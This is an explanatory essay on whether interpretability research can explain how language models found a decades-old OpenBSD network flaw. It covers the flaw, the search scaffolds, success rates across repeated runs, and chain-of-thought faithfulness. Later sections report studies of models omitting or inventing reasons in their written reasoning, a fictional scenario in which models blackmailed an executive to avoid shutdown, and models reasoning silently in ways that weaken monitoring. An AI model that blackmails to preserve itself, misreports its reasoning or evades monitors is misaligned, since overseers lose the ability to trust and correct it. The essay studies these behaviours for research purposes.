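# Can interpretability explain why a neural network found a particular vulnerability?

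## What happens when a language model finds a vulnerability?

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its designers meant to prevent, such as reading another person's files or shutting down a machine from across the internet. Security specialists have long looked for such flaws by reading code and running automated tests. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now find them too, including some that specialists and tools had missed for decades. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic report that Claude found more than 500 "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the people who maintain the software, in well-tested open-source programs.

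Programmers write the procedure that trains a language model, but not the rules the model follows to find a vulnerability. The training procedure sets billions of numbers in the model's neural network, and nobody chose their individual roles. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out, from those numbers and the calculations that use them, how a trained network arrives at its output. A real case makes it easier to judge whether interpretability could explain one particular discovery. In early 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, and both the flaw and the search are on public record.

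### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A token can be a common word, part of a rarer one, or, in code, a name or a bracket. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the previous layer's results. Most layers contain neurons and attention heads. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs a single number. An attention head carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. When the model reads a line of code that uses a variable, attention heads can bring in information from the line where the variable got its value, even if that was forty lines earlier.

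The weights stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the internal numbers that the network computes while it processes a particular input, and they change with every input. A forward pass runs the input through all the layers once and produces a probability for each possible next token. In sampling, a program draws one of those tokens at random, favouring the likelier ones, adds it to the text and starts another forward pass. A long task therefore takes many thousands of forward passes, each followed by a draw. Two attempts by the same model at the same task can diverge because a difference in one early draw led them to different functions.

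Training sets a neural network's weights. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge collection of text and code, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Developers then train the model further to make it useful as an assistant. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and an algorithm changes the weights to make highly rated behaviour more likely. On a programming task, the score might depend on whether the code passes its tests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the training data for Mythos Preview combined public text from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, and "substantial post-training" followed the pretraining.

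### The flaw in OpenBSD

OpenBSD is a free operating system, common in firewalls and routers, whose developers are known for being strict about security. The flaw was in its handling of TCP, the protocol that much of the internet uses to deliver data complete and in order. The sender numbers the bytes it sends, and the receiver acknowledges what has arrived. In the original design, the receiver could acknowledge data only up to the first gap, so one lost packet could force the sender to resend everything after it. Selective acknowledgement, which OpenBSD added in 1998, lets the receiver confirm separate ranges. The sender keeps a list of "holes", the ranges it has sent but the receiver has not yet confirmed. Each new acknowledgement shrinks or deletes holes, or adds one at the end of the list.

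*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. OpenBSD checked that the end of an acknowledged range lay within the data currently in transit, but did not check the start. This omission was harmless on its own, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.

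The same function had a second weakness further down. If a single acknowledgement deleted the only hole in the list and also required a new one at the end, the program would try to attach the new hole to an entry that no longer existed. That error crashes the kernel, the core of the operating system, and with it the whole machine. But the combination looked impossible, because no ordinary number could meet both conditions for the start of the acknowledged range. It has to be at or before the start of the hole for the hole to be deleted, and beyond the highest byte acknowledged so far, which is further along, for a new hole to be added.

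A byte number can count as both earlier than the start of the hole and later than the highest acknowledged byte, because TCP's byte numbers wrap around. They run up to about four billion and then start again at zero, like the hours on a clock. OpenBSD compared two of these numbers by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the result, which amounts to measuring the distance by the shorter way round. Suppose the hole starts at 1 o'clock and the highest acknowledged byte is at 3 o'clock. The shorter way from 1 to 8 is five hours back, so 8 counts as earlier than 1. The shorter way from 3 to 8 is five hours forward, so 8 also counts as later than 3.

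In genuine traffic, the numbers are close together and the comparison gives the right answer. It fails only when they are so far apart that the result of the subtraction is too large for the space reserved for it and its sign flips, which is called signed integer overflow. Because OpenBSD did not check the start of the range, an attacker could send a number far enough away to cause this overflow. Both conditions were then true at once, and the kernel crashed.

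The small patch that OpenBSD (2026) issued in March adds the missing check on the start of the range and also checks that there is an entry to attach a new hole to. A programmer's comment beside the second change states the old assumption that the last hole in the list always exists ("it's not NULL"). Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9*, an article for the German technology site heise, counts three lines of code and notes that OpenBSD filed the patch as a "reliability fix". Plura also thinks the crash probably never occurred in practice. An attacker can use the flaw to crash a machine repeatedly, which can keep a service offline, and Carlini and colleagues rate it the most critical vulnerability their search found in OpenBSD.

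Experts had examined this function before. *TCP SACK Security Issue in OpenBSD* (Plevinsky and Vainshtein, 2019) describes a study by two researchers at the security firm Check Point of selective acknowledgement in several systems, including OpenBSD. It reports a different weakness, which let an attacker make the list of holes so long that the processor spent more and more time on it. The check remained missing for another six years. Automated testing was also unlikely to find the flaw. Fuzzing, the usual method, feeds a program enormous numbers of random inputs and waits for a crash. Plura points out that fuzzing would have had to hit on a start value about two billion places away from the real gap.

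### How Anthropic ran the search

Anthropic ran its model on OpenBSD's code using a scaffold, an ordinary program that gives a model files, tools and instructions and starts its runs. A run is one complete attempt at the task, from the prompt to the final report. The simple scaffold that Carlini and colleagues describe sets up an isolated environment with no internet access, containing the software's source code and a working copy that the model can run. The model first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that processes raw data from the internet or handles logins might get a 5.

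The scaffold then starts many copies of the model, or agents, and works down the ranking. Each agent focuses on a different file, because otherwise hundreds of them might report the same bug. Their prompt is a paragraph that amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." An agent typically reads the code, writes down a suspected bug, runs the software to test for it, adds debugging output where that helps, and repeats the process. It then reports either no bug or a bug with a demonstration and steps to reproduce it. A final agent judges whether the reported bug is real and interesting, which filters out valid but trivial bugs. Human review starts only after this step, when Anthropic has professionals validate the most serious reports before it contacts the software's maintainers.

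A run's success depends heavily on testing. The search concentrated on errors in how programs use memory, which existing tools can detect as they happen, leaving little doubt that the error is real. The agent's first guess can therefore be wrong, as long as it is worth testing and the model can interpret the result. Any account of how a run succeeded has to cover both the network and the software and tools around it.

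Anthropic made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD for less than $20,000 in total, or under $20 a run on average. The runs produced several dozen other findings, where a finding is one event in which a model correctly identifies one particular vulnerability. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. One in a thousand is also not a sound estimate of the model's chance of spotting the flaw, because the scaffold spread the agents over different files, and Carlini and colleagues do not say how many started on the file with the TCP code.

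Other tests give some idea of how hard the flaw is to recognise once a model has the right code. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight smaller models the relevant piece of OpenBSD, with one question each and no tools. GPT-OSS-120b, which anyone can download and which uses only 5.1 billion of its weights on each token, explained the whole chain of errors and proposed essentially the same fix that OpenBSD had made. Kimi K2 recovered part of the chain, and Qwen3 32B described the code as robust. Fort works for AISLE, a firm with a competing system. Someone who already knew the answer had also picked out the code, so the experiment tests how well models recognise the flaw and hardly at all how well they search for it. Larger models differ just as sharply. In a trial by the firm Vidoc, reported in The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the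 OpenBSD vulnerability in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none.

A correct vulnerability report doesn't always show that a model understood the flaw. Fort also gave six models the flawed and repaired versions of a function from FreeBSD, a related operating system, three times each. All six flagged the flawed version every time, but only GPT-OSS-120b judged the repaired version safe every time. Most of the others still reported the vulnerability after it had been fixed, and supported the claim with false technical arguments. A model that calls dangerous-looking code vulnerable will sometimes be right for reasons that have little to do with the actual defect. The OpenBSD report was stronger because it identified the specific chain of errors and came from a process that included running the software.

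### What is left to explain

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to do any of this. Carlini and colleagues write that the abilities emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. This account applies to one company's model, and IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI says it did train its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's statement also covers only the aim of the training, not how much the model had read about security. Carlini and colleagues also write that language models have an "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs". How training turned such material into a working skill is a separate and difficult question.

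The OpenBSD case rules out only one explanation, simple recall. Nobody had described the flaw before, so the model cannot have been repeating a description from its training data. Recall is a real possibility with older flaws. When Anthropic's researchers asked Mythos Preview to exploit Linux vulnerabilities that were already public, it referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases. This is a large part of why they tested it on undiscovered flaws.

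Some of the vulnerabilities that language models find can be explained by how much money is spent on the search. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, separates finding a vulnerability from exploiting one, which means building an attack that uses it. The review finds a clear advance in exploitation. It is more cautious about finding vulnerabilities, because Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos Preview with selected partners came with up to $100 million in credits, and a larger search turns up more flaws with any model. Earlier models were also already good at finding vulnerabilities, and in the heavily audited code library curl, Mythos Preview found only one, which was minor, and raised four false alarms. But a bigger budget explains only why an agent reached the right file, not how that agent connected a range check that covered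 the end but not the start to a later comparison that could go wrong.

The flaw itself can be explained completely with a clock face and three lines of code, but the way the model found it has no such explanation. An observer can tell what the agent did from the prompt, the commands it ran and its final report. These records don't show which calculations made the suspicion likely, or why another agent with the same weights might have read the same lines and moved on. The question "why did it find this one?" can also mean several different things.

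Interpretability researchers study a model's calculations directly by recording activations during forward passes and looking for patterns that represent something recognisable, such as an unchecked value. They also alter or switch off parts of the network to see whether the output changes, which helps distinguish the parts that produce an answer from those that are merely active at the same time.

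All of this requires access to the model's weights. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview, which found the OpenBSD flaw, only to selected partners and has not released its weights, so outsiders cannot study it this way. The weights of GPT-OSS-120b are public, and a laboratory with enough computing power could examine how that model recognises the same flaw when given the code. However, this would explain a different network doing the easier half of the task.

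## What would it mean to explain why it found that one?

A person who asks why Mythos Preview found the OpenBSD flaw could want to know any of four things: which reasoning steps led to the flaw, which calculations the network used to recognise it, why this run succeeded where others failed, or which part of the training produced the ability. Each question needs different evidence, and a good answer to one may not answer the others.

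### Four questions in one

The steps of reasoning are the intermediate conclusions a model reaches on the way to its report. Finding the OpenBSD flaw required at least three: the code doesn't check the start of the acknowledged range, a later line can attach a new hole to an entry that no longer exists, and byte numbers wrap around, so a single number can meet both conditions for reaching that line. Carlini and colleagues describe the missing check first, but the model could just as well have started at the dangerous line and worked back. An explanation would give the order in which the model reached these conclusions and show that the later ones depended on the earlier ones.

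Such a list would still not explain how the network got from lines of code to the first conclusion. An account of the internal computation would identify parts of the network whose activations represent something like "nothing has checked this value", and show that they make the suspicion more likely to appear in the output. Researchers could test this account by switching those parts off, which should stop the network from flagging the code but leave it able to describe what the function does. Artificially switching them on should also make the network flag the repaired version.

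To explain why one run succeeded, an investigator has to compare it with other runs of the same model. The weights are the same in every run, so the difference must come from the agent's input, such as the file it started on, or from random token sampling. An explanation would include how likely success was from that starting point and where in the run the odds improved.

Answering the question about training requires comparing the model with versions of it that were trained differently. An answer might be that the model would have found the flaw once in a thousand tries, instead of once in fifty, if its training data had not included certain discussions of wraparound in network code. These figures are invented, but a real answer would have this form, and nobody can get it from a single run.

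Interpretability covers only part of this. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) counts an explanation as mechanistic only if it concerns the network itself, not the sampling method or the surrounding system. By that definition, interpretability could explain why the network gave a certain token a high probability, but not why sampling then selected it.

### One flaw, a hundred runs

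The OpenBSD search is a poor case for studying luck because its agents started on different files. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes an older experiment that varied only the draws. In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan tested OpenAI's then-new model o3 on a Linux kernel flaw he had already found by hand. The flaw was in ksmbd, the part of the kernel that shares files over a network. During one kind of login, the code could free the memory that held a user's record and then keep using it.

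Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, or 27,000 tokens, and sent the same request 100 times, with no tools and no scaffold. In the prompt, Heelan told the model to look for this type of error and to prefer reporting nothing to raising a false alarm. o3 found the flaw in 8 runs. Heelan also counts 66 runs that reported no bug and 28 false alarms, for a total of 102. Heelan doesn't explain the discrepancy, though the 28 may count reports rather than runs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 in none.

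In a second test, Heelan supplied the code for all the commands that ksmbd handles, about 12,000 lines or 100,000 tokens. o3 found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs, but in another run it reported a similar flaw that Heelan had not known about. When one connection logs off, the code frees the user's record even though a second connection to the same session may still be using it.

These rates show how much repetition can achieve. If a single run succeeds with probability p, then n independent runs all fail with probability (1−p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1−(1−p)^n.

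| Number of runs | Chance of at least one success, p = 8% | Chance of at least one success, p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 1% |
| 10 | 57% | 10% |
| 50 | 98% | 39% |
| 100 | 99.98% | 63% |

A 90% chance of finding the vulnerability at least once takes 28 runs with the shorter input and 230 with the longer one. These figures rest on rough success rates, since each test had only 100 runs. A standard 95% interval for the rate is about 4% to 15% with the shorter input and 0.2% to 5% with the longer one.

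Suppose run 37 was one of the eight successes and run 36 was a failure. The weights, prompt and code explain why o3 had roughly an 8% chance of success, and an account of the network could in principle explain why that chance was not 0% or 50%. But none of this explains why run 37 succeeded and run 36 failed, because the two runs differed only in the tokens sampled. A complete record of those tokens would let us retrace run 37, though it would only list the tokens that happened to come up.

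A better answer would identify which sampled tokens mattered. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) hypothesizes that replacing a single token with another likely one can significantly change the outcome of the text that follows. A researcher could cut a successful run at several points and have the model continue from each one many times. If the success rate jumped from 8% to 60% once the text mentioned a second connection, most of the luck would have been in getting that mention. Explaining why the mention was unlikely and why it helped so much would still require studying the network itself.

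The eight successes may not have followed the same path, either. Heelan's fix for the first flaw cleared the reference to the user's record just after freeing it, which was inadequate because another connection could use the record between the two steps. o3 proposed the same fix in some of its reports and pointed out the problem in others. In a comment under the post, Heelan recommends thinking of such runs as something like fuzzing, "where you are sampling from a distribution".

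Repeated runs still matter with newer models. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) gave ten inexpensive models the files containing 95 published vulnerabilities and ran each model four times under identical conditions. In 62% of the cases where a model found a vulnerability at least once, it missed it in at least one other run. On average, one run found 68% of what four runs found together.

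However, the formula applies to repeated attempts at one flaw with one setup, and it misleads when p is an average over many flaws. Suppose a model has a 16% chance of spotting one flaw and no chance of spotting another. Its average is 8%, but a hundred runs on each will almost certainly find the first and never find the second. The HoF-Bench data have a somewhat similar pattern. A statistical model that predicted each success rate from the AI model's strength and the flaw's difficulty fitted much better once it let the rates vary around those predictions.

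### Model, scaffold, file and luck

Heelan's experiment gives some idea of how much the model and the choice of code matter. Three models received the same prompt and code and had 8, 3 and 0 successes. When o3 received nearly four times as much code, its success rate fell to about an eighth of what it had been, so a scaffold that narrows the search can matter a great deal. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an account of using Mythos Preview on the company's own software, estimates that a single agent session usefully covers perhaps a tenth of a percent of a 100,000-line project.

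Two security firms have published tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the OpenBSD flaw, and the tests differ in how much code the model had to consider at once. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes giving each model a plain request to find the vulnerability, eight times with the whole file and eight times with only the flawed function. Vidoc's trial, mentioned earlier and described in *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, used a more elaborate scaffold. The model first planned how to divide the file into sections, and a separate agent then examined each section and could consult the rest of the code.

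| What the model worked on | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file (Semgrep) | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Flawed function only (Semgrep) | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| File divided into sections (Vidoc Security) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Dividing the file seems to have helped Claude Opus 4.6 a great deal and GPT-5.4 not at all. The value of a scaffold therefore depends on the model inside it, so credit can't be split between the two in fixed percentages. However, the two firms graded the answers differently, and the samples are small. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would still fail eight times in a row about 6% of the time.

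Semgrep's scoring also shows that in seven of its eight attempts at the function, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the missing check and the write to a missing entry, but not the wraparound that connects them. GPT-5.4 never identified the wraparound.

This matters for the test by Stanislav Fort's firm AISLE, in which the much smaller GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole chain. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the prompt, which instructed the models to consider how the comparisons behave when sequence numbers wrap around. So the models received the right function and a strong hint about the step Claude Opus 4.6 usually missed. Fort acknowledges the hints and calls the results an upper bound on what these models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

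AISLE's models did better on a simpler flaw that Mythos Preview had found in FreeBSD, where the code copies data from the network into a space too small for it. All eight recognised it, including one that uses only 3.6 billion weights per token. AISLE again gave them the relevant function and told them that the length of the data came from the network. Semgrep objects that showing a model the right place removes the need to search for it. Fort replies that a well-designed scaffold would itself give the model small, relevant pieces of code.

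Fort tried to demonstrate this in *System Over Model*, with a simple scanner that passes every file in a project to a cheap model. GPT-OSS-120b found the flaw in all three runs when given the whole 1,653-line FreeBSD file, and a smaller version found it in two of three. The scanner then went through about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel and produced hundreds of candidates. Fort's team reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising and found a number of real bugs. This answers the objection well for flaws that are easy to recognise, because cheap models can check every file. But Fort doesn't report finding the OpenBSD flaw this way.

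A programmer who blogs as antirez goes further and argues that a weaker model would never find the OpenBSD flaw, however often it ran. In antirez's own trials, weak models mentioned the missing check and the overflow but did not understand why the combination was dangerous. In the formula, this means p is zero. A series of failures can't establish that, because a very small p could produce the same result. Still, the argument is a good reason not to treat every failure as bad luck.

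Researchers would need to run Mythos Preview on that one file many times, then repeat the runs with another model, another scaffold or less of the surrounding code, to estimate how much each contributed to the original finding. The variation among identical runs would show how much luck contributed.

### What a good explanation has to do

An explanation of how the network contributed to a finding should be causal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for a continuous chain of steps from cause to result, rather than a correlation. Showing that certain activations rise whenever the model reads networking code would not be enough.

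The explanation also has to be faithful, meaning it describes what this network does, not just a sensible way to do the task. In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness as how well an explanation fits the model. The clock-face account of the OpenBSD flaw is correct but may not resemble anything Mythos Preview computed.

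Completeness has a formal definition for circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out one step of a computation. A researcher removes the same parts, K, from the proposed circuit, C, and the whole model, M, then compares their scores, F, on the task. The circuit is complete if |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| stays small for every choice of K within C.

Testing with parts removed matters because a network can have a backup route. Suppose it has two ways of flagging a value as possibly unchecked, and the proposed circuit contains only one. With nothing removed, the circuit may score as well as the whole model. When the researcher disables the known route in both, the model still succeeds but the circuit fails, which shows that the circuit is missing something. A circuit should also contain no unnecessary parts, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers can't always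 satisfy all these criteria at once. For most purposes, it is more realistic to aim for a circuit that is complete enough than for one that is fully complete.

An explanation should be much shorter than the computation it explains. A list of all the network's arithmetic would be faithful and complete, but too long to be useful to a reader. GPT-OSS-120b uses 5.1 billion weights per token, so a run of 10,000 tokens involves 51 trillion uses of a weight. There is no settled way to measure the length of an explanation. One can count the things it mentions, the information needed to write it down, or the length of the shortest program that would generate it, and these measures can rank explanations differently.

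Finally, an explanation should predict cases that researchers did not use to construct it. Suppose they propose that the model found the OpenBSD flaw by detecting that the code checks one end of a range but not the other. The model should then still flag the code when the variables are renamed, stop flagging it when a programmer adds the missing check, and flag unrelated software with the same omission. If the researchers have to add an exception after each failed prediction, the explanation is probably wrong. Even if the predictions hold, other explanations may meet the same standards.

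### How the purpose changes the standard

It is often possible to check whether a vulnerability report is true without examining the model that produced it. If a demonstration crashes the OpenBSD kernel, the flaw is real, regardless of why the model suspected it. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic sent the makers of Firefox 112 bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6 and that all were genuine; confirming them did not require explaining the network.

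Other reports come with no such proof. An error in deciding which certificates to trust may never crash anything, so a reviewer has to follow the argument about the code. A report that finds no bug is even harder to check. In Heelan's first test, o3 reported no bug in 66 runs on code that contained one. Explaining the network could be useful here if it showed whether the model had detected the dangerous step and discounted it, or had never detected it.

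Forecasting what models will be able to find depends more on accurate predictions than on understanding the mechanism. In HoF-Bench, the median model found 81% of the vulnerabilities in JavaScript, 63% of those in PHP and 31% of those in C when it was also given a short security briefing on the code. These figures are a reasonable guide to how similar models will perform on similar code, even without examining a network's internals. They are a weaker guide to new kinds of flaws or models trained differently, where a causal explanation could help.

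Removing the ability from a model requires the most complete explanation, because a single overlooked route could preserve it. Developers would also need to know what else depends on the same parts of the model. According to Carlini and colleagues, the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at exploiting vulnerabilities also made it better at fixing them, so removing one skill could damage the other.

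## Does the model's written reasoning already give the answer?

The simplest way to find out why a model found a vulnerability is to read what it wrote during the run. A model like Mythos Preview works largely in text. The log contains its written reasoning, often called a chain of thought, along with the commands it issued and their results, which the scaffold added to the text the model read next. If the model wrote down why it suspected the OpenBSD code, there may be little left for interpretability to explain.

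### What the log contains

A log records much more than the final report. It shows which files the agent opened and in what order, which flaws it suspected, how it tested them, what the debugger printed and which ideas it gave up. In the OpenBSD case, a reader could look up when the agent first mentioned the missing check and whether it initially dismissed the omission as harmless.

The published account by Carlini and colleagues is a summary rather than a log, so the order in which it presents the errors is weak evidence of how the run went.

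Of the four "why" questions, a log is most useful for the one about reasoning steps. It also helps explain why one run succeeded if there are other logs to compare. For example, two failed runs may both report no bug, but their logs can show that one agent never opened the right function, while the other noticed the missing check and thought it didn't matter. A log is much less useful for explaining how the network got from lines of code to a suspicion, and it contains almost no evidence about the role of training. An agent may write that some code resembles an old bug, but it can't look up its training data, so that remark is itself output that needs explaining.

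### Hints that models don't mention

Even for the reasoning steps, the log is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that the steps in the text are the ones that produced the answer. Researchers can't easily observe those steps directly, so they usually look for behaviour that conflicts with the text. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that supports the same answer to two contradictory questions with different reasoning each time. An older approach is to alter the text and check whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into models' reasoning or paraphrased it in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, and found that the answers depended heavily on the text in some tasks and hardly at all in others.

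The best-known experiments use hints. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chen and colleagues also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often made up a justification for the wrong answer, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame.

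Young repeated the basic experiment with 12 newer or comparable open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and had little to do with how many weights a model used per token.

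GPT-OSS-120b, the model that explained the whole OpenBSD flaw in Fort's test, came second with an average of 84.9%. But when the hint was a claim that the model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation, it acknowledged the hint only 16.7% of the time. So a model with a high average may still fail to mention a particular influence.

These percentages also depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the experiment by Chen and colleagues and 74.8% in Young's, which Young attributes partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, measured 59% for the same model and 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young's average rises from 69.7% to 82.6% with a different grading method. Young also ran each question only once with each hint, so some answers may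 have changed by chance, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge. None of these figures can be used as the probability that a vulnerability log is misleading.

A model's final bug report probably omits even more than its written reasoning does. In a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. The models only had to pick one option, so they had little reason to explain their answers, but an outsider who sees only a bug report would similarly miss anything mentioned only in the reasoning.

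In a vulnerability search, many things could influence the model without appearing in its written reasoning, including a high rating for the file, a programmer's worried comment or the request to find a vulnerability. Influences that lead an agent to a real flaw are helpful, and helpful influences may be the hardest to see. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

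A model that fails to mention a hint may still have used the steps it wrote down. According to Exame, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

### Rerunning a search from one sentence

Researchers can also test whether a particular sentence affected the outcome, without judging the text as a whole. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut off a model's reasoning just before a sentence and let the model continue 100 times. They do the same with the sentence in place and compare the answers. This is called resampling. Some of the new continuations begin with a sentence that means the same as the original, so the main comparison leaves these out. The importance of a sentence S is

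importance(S) = Σ P₀(a) · ln[P₀(a) / P₁(a)]

where the sum covers all possible answers a, P₁(a) is the probability of an answer with S in place, and P₀(a) is its probability when a sentence with a different meaning replaces S. The result, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the sentence makes no difference and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart.

*Thought Anchors* gives the example of a model working out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four binary digits, so the model's reasoning at first pointed to 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. From sentence 6 to sentence 12 of the reasoning, the proportion of continuations that reached the right answer fell steadily. It rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposed converting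 the number to decimal and then to binary. An older method, which stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, missed this rise because the model had not yet done the conversion.

Bogdan and colleagues examined 20 samples of written reasoning, all by one fairly small model working on ten maths problems. Sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step generally mattered more than those in which it recalled a fact or did a calculation.

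In a vulnerability search, researchers would test the sentence in which the agent first writes down its suspicion, for example that nothing checks the start of the range. They would restore the files and the running software to their state at that point, replace the sentence with another that the model could have written, and run the search to the end 100 times. Each run either finds the flaw or doesn't, so they could compare success rates with and without the original sentence. If the agent finds the flaw in 50% of runs with the sentence and 5% without it, the sentence was a turning point. If the rates were 50% and 45%, the agent would probably have found the flaw anyway, and 100 reruns would be too few to distinguish the difference from chance.

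The agent can have the same idea again after the sentence is removed. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the idea each time it returns and counts the replacements needed to keep it out of the rest of the text, a number it calls the idea's resilience. If the suspicion about the missing check kept returning, the model was likely to have it eventually when working with that code. If it disappeared after one replacement, this run may have differed from others because the model happened, by luck, to have the suspicion.

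Macar and colleagues also show that a stated reason can have almost no effect on what a model does. They gave four models a fictional scenario in which an executive plans to shut the model down and company emails reveal that the executive is having an affair. In runs that ended in blackmail, the reasoning sometimes included sentences about the model's own survival, but removing them barely changed the outcome. These sentences had importance scores of about 0.001 to 0.003, compared with 0.49 for the invented jump from 5% to 50%. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence. An agent's explanation of why a line of code looks dangerous could also be true but have had no effect on whether the agent found the vulnerability.

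The replacement sentence has to be one the model might have written itself. In experiments on blackmail, handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns did little to prevent it, while similar sentences sampled from the model sometimes prevented it completely. The models often ignored or quickly overrode text that didn't fit what they had written so far. So if a researcher types "this check is probably fine" into a log and nothing changes, that is only weak evidence that the original sentence didn't matter.

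Resampling can also reveal influences that are missing from the written reasoning. Macar and colleagues chose 40 questions on which a hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they took one piece of reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it, copied its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint, and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small decisions, including whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. Researchers could use the same method to test whether a high file rating makes an agent slower to dismiss each oddity it finds.

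The main obstacle is cost. The texts in *Thought Anchors* had 144 sentences on average, so 100 reruns per sentence would require about 14,400 continuations for one maths answer. The successful OpenBSD run cost up to $50. If a rerun from an average point costs half as much as a whole run, testing 100 sentences with 100 reruns each would cost up to $250,000. Testing ten well-chosen sentences would cost up to $25,000, a little more than Anthropic's entire search of OpenBSD.

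### Steps that models no longer write down

Resampling can only test sentences a model has written, and newer models can do more without writing anything. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports that some are weakening faster than expected.

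One of AISI's tests measures how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best model tested earlier had solved problems that would take such a student about six minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the model took.

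This ability seems to be a by-product of making models better. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that models whose pretraining has made them better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without written steps. Some changes to the network's design also improve this ability. A model with no tendency to conceal its reasoning can therefore still leave steps out of its log, because it no longer needs to write them down.

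Finding the OpenBSD flaw takes only a few steps of reasoning. Maths problems are an imperfect guide to reading code, but a model with this ability might connect the missing check, the missing list entry and the wraparound before it writes about any of them. The first relevant sentence in the log would then be a complete diagnosis. Resampling would correctly identify that sentence as decisive, but it would not show the steps that led to it.

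Developers may be able to counteract this trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning carries more information about its output. In three models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor, this training made it more useful. In other models, it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. However, text can be very informative about the answer without revealing where the answer came from. If an agent always wrote "the start of the range is unchecked" before reporting the flaw, a reader could easily predict the report but still wouldn't know what had drawn the agent's attention to the range.

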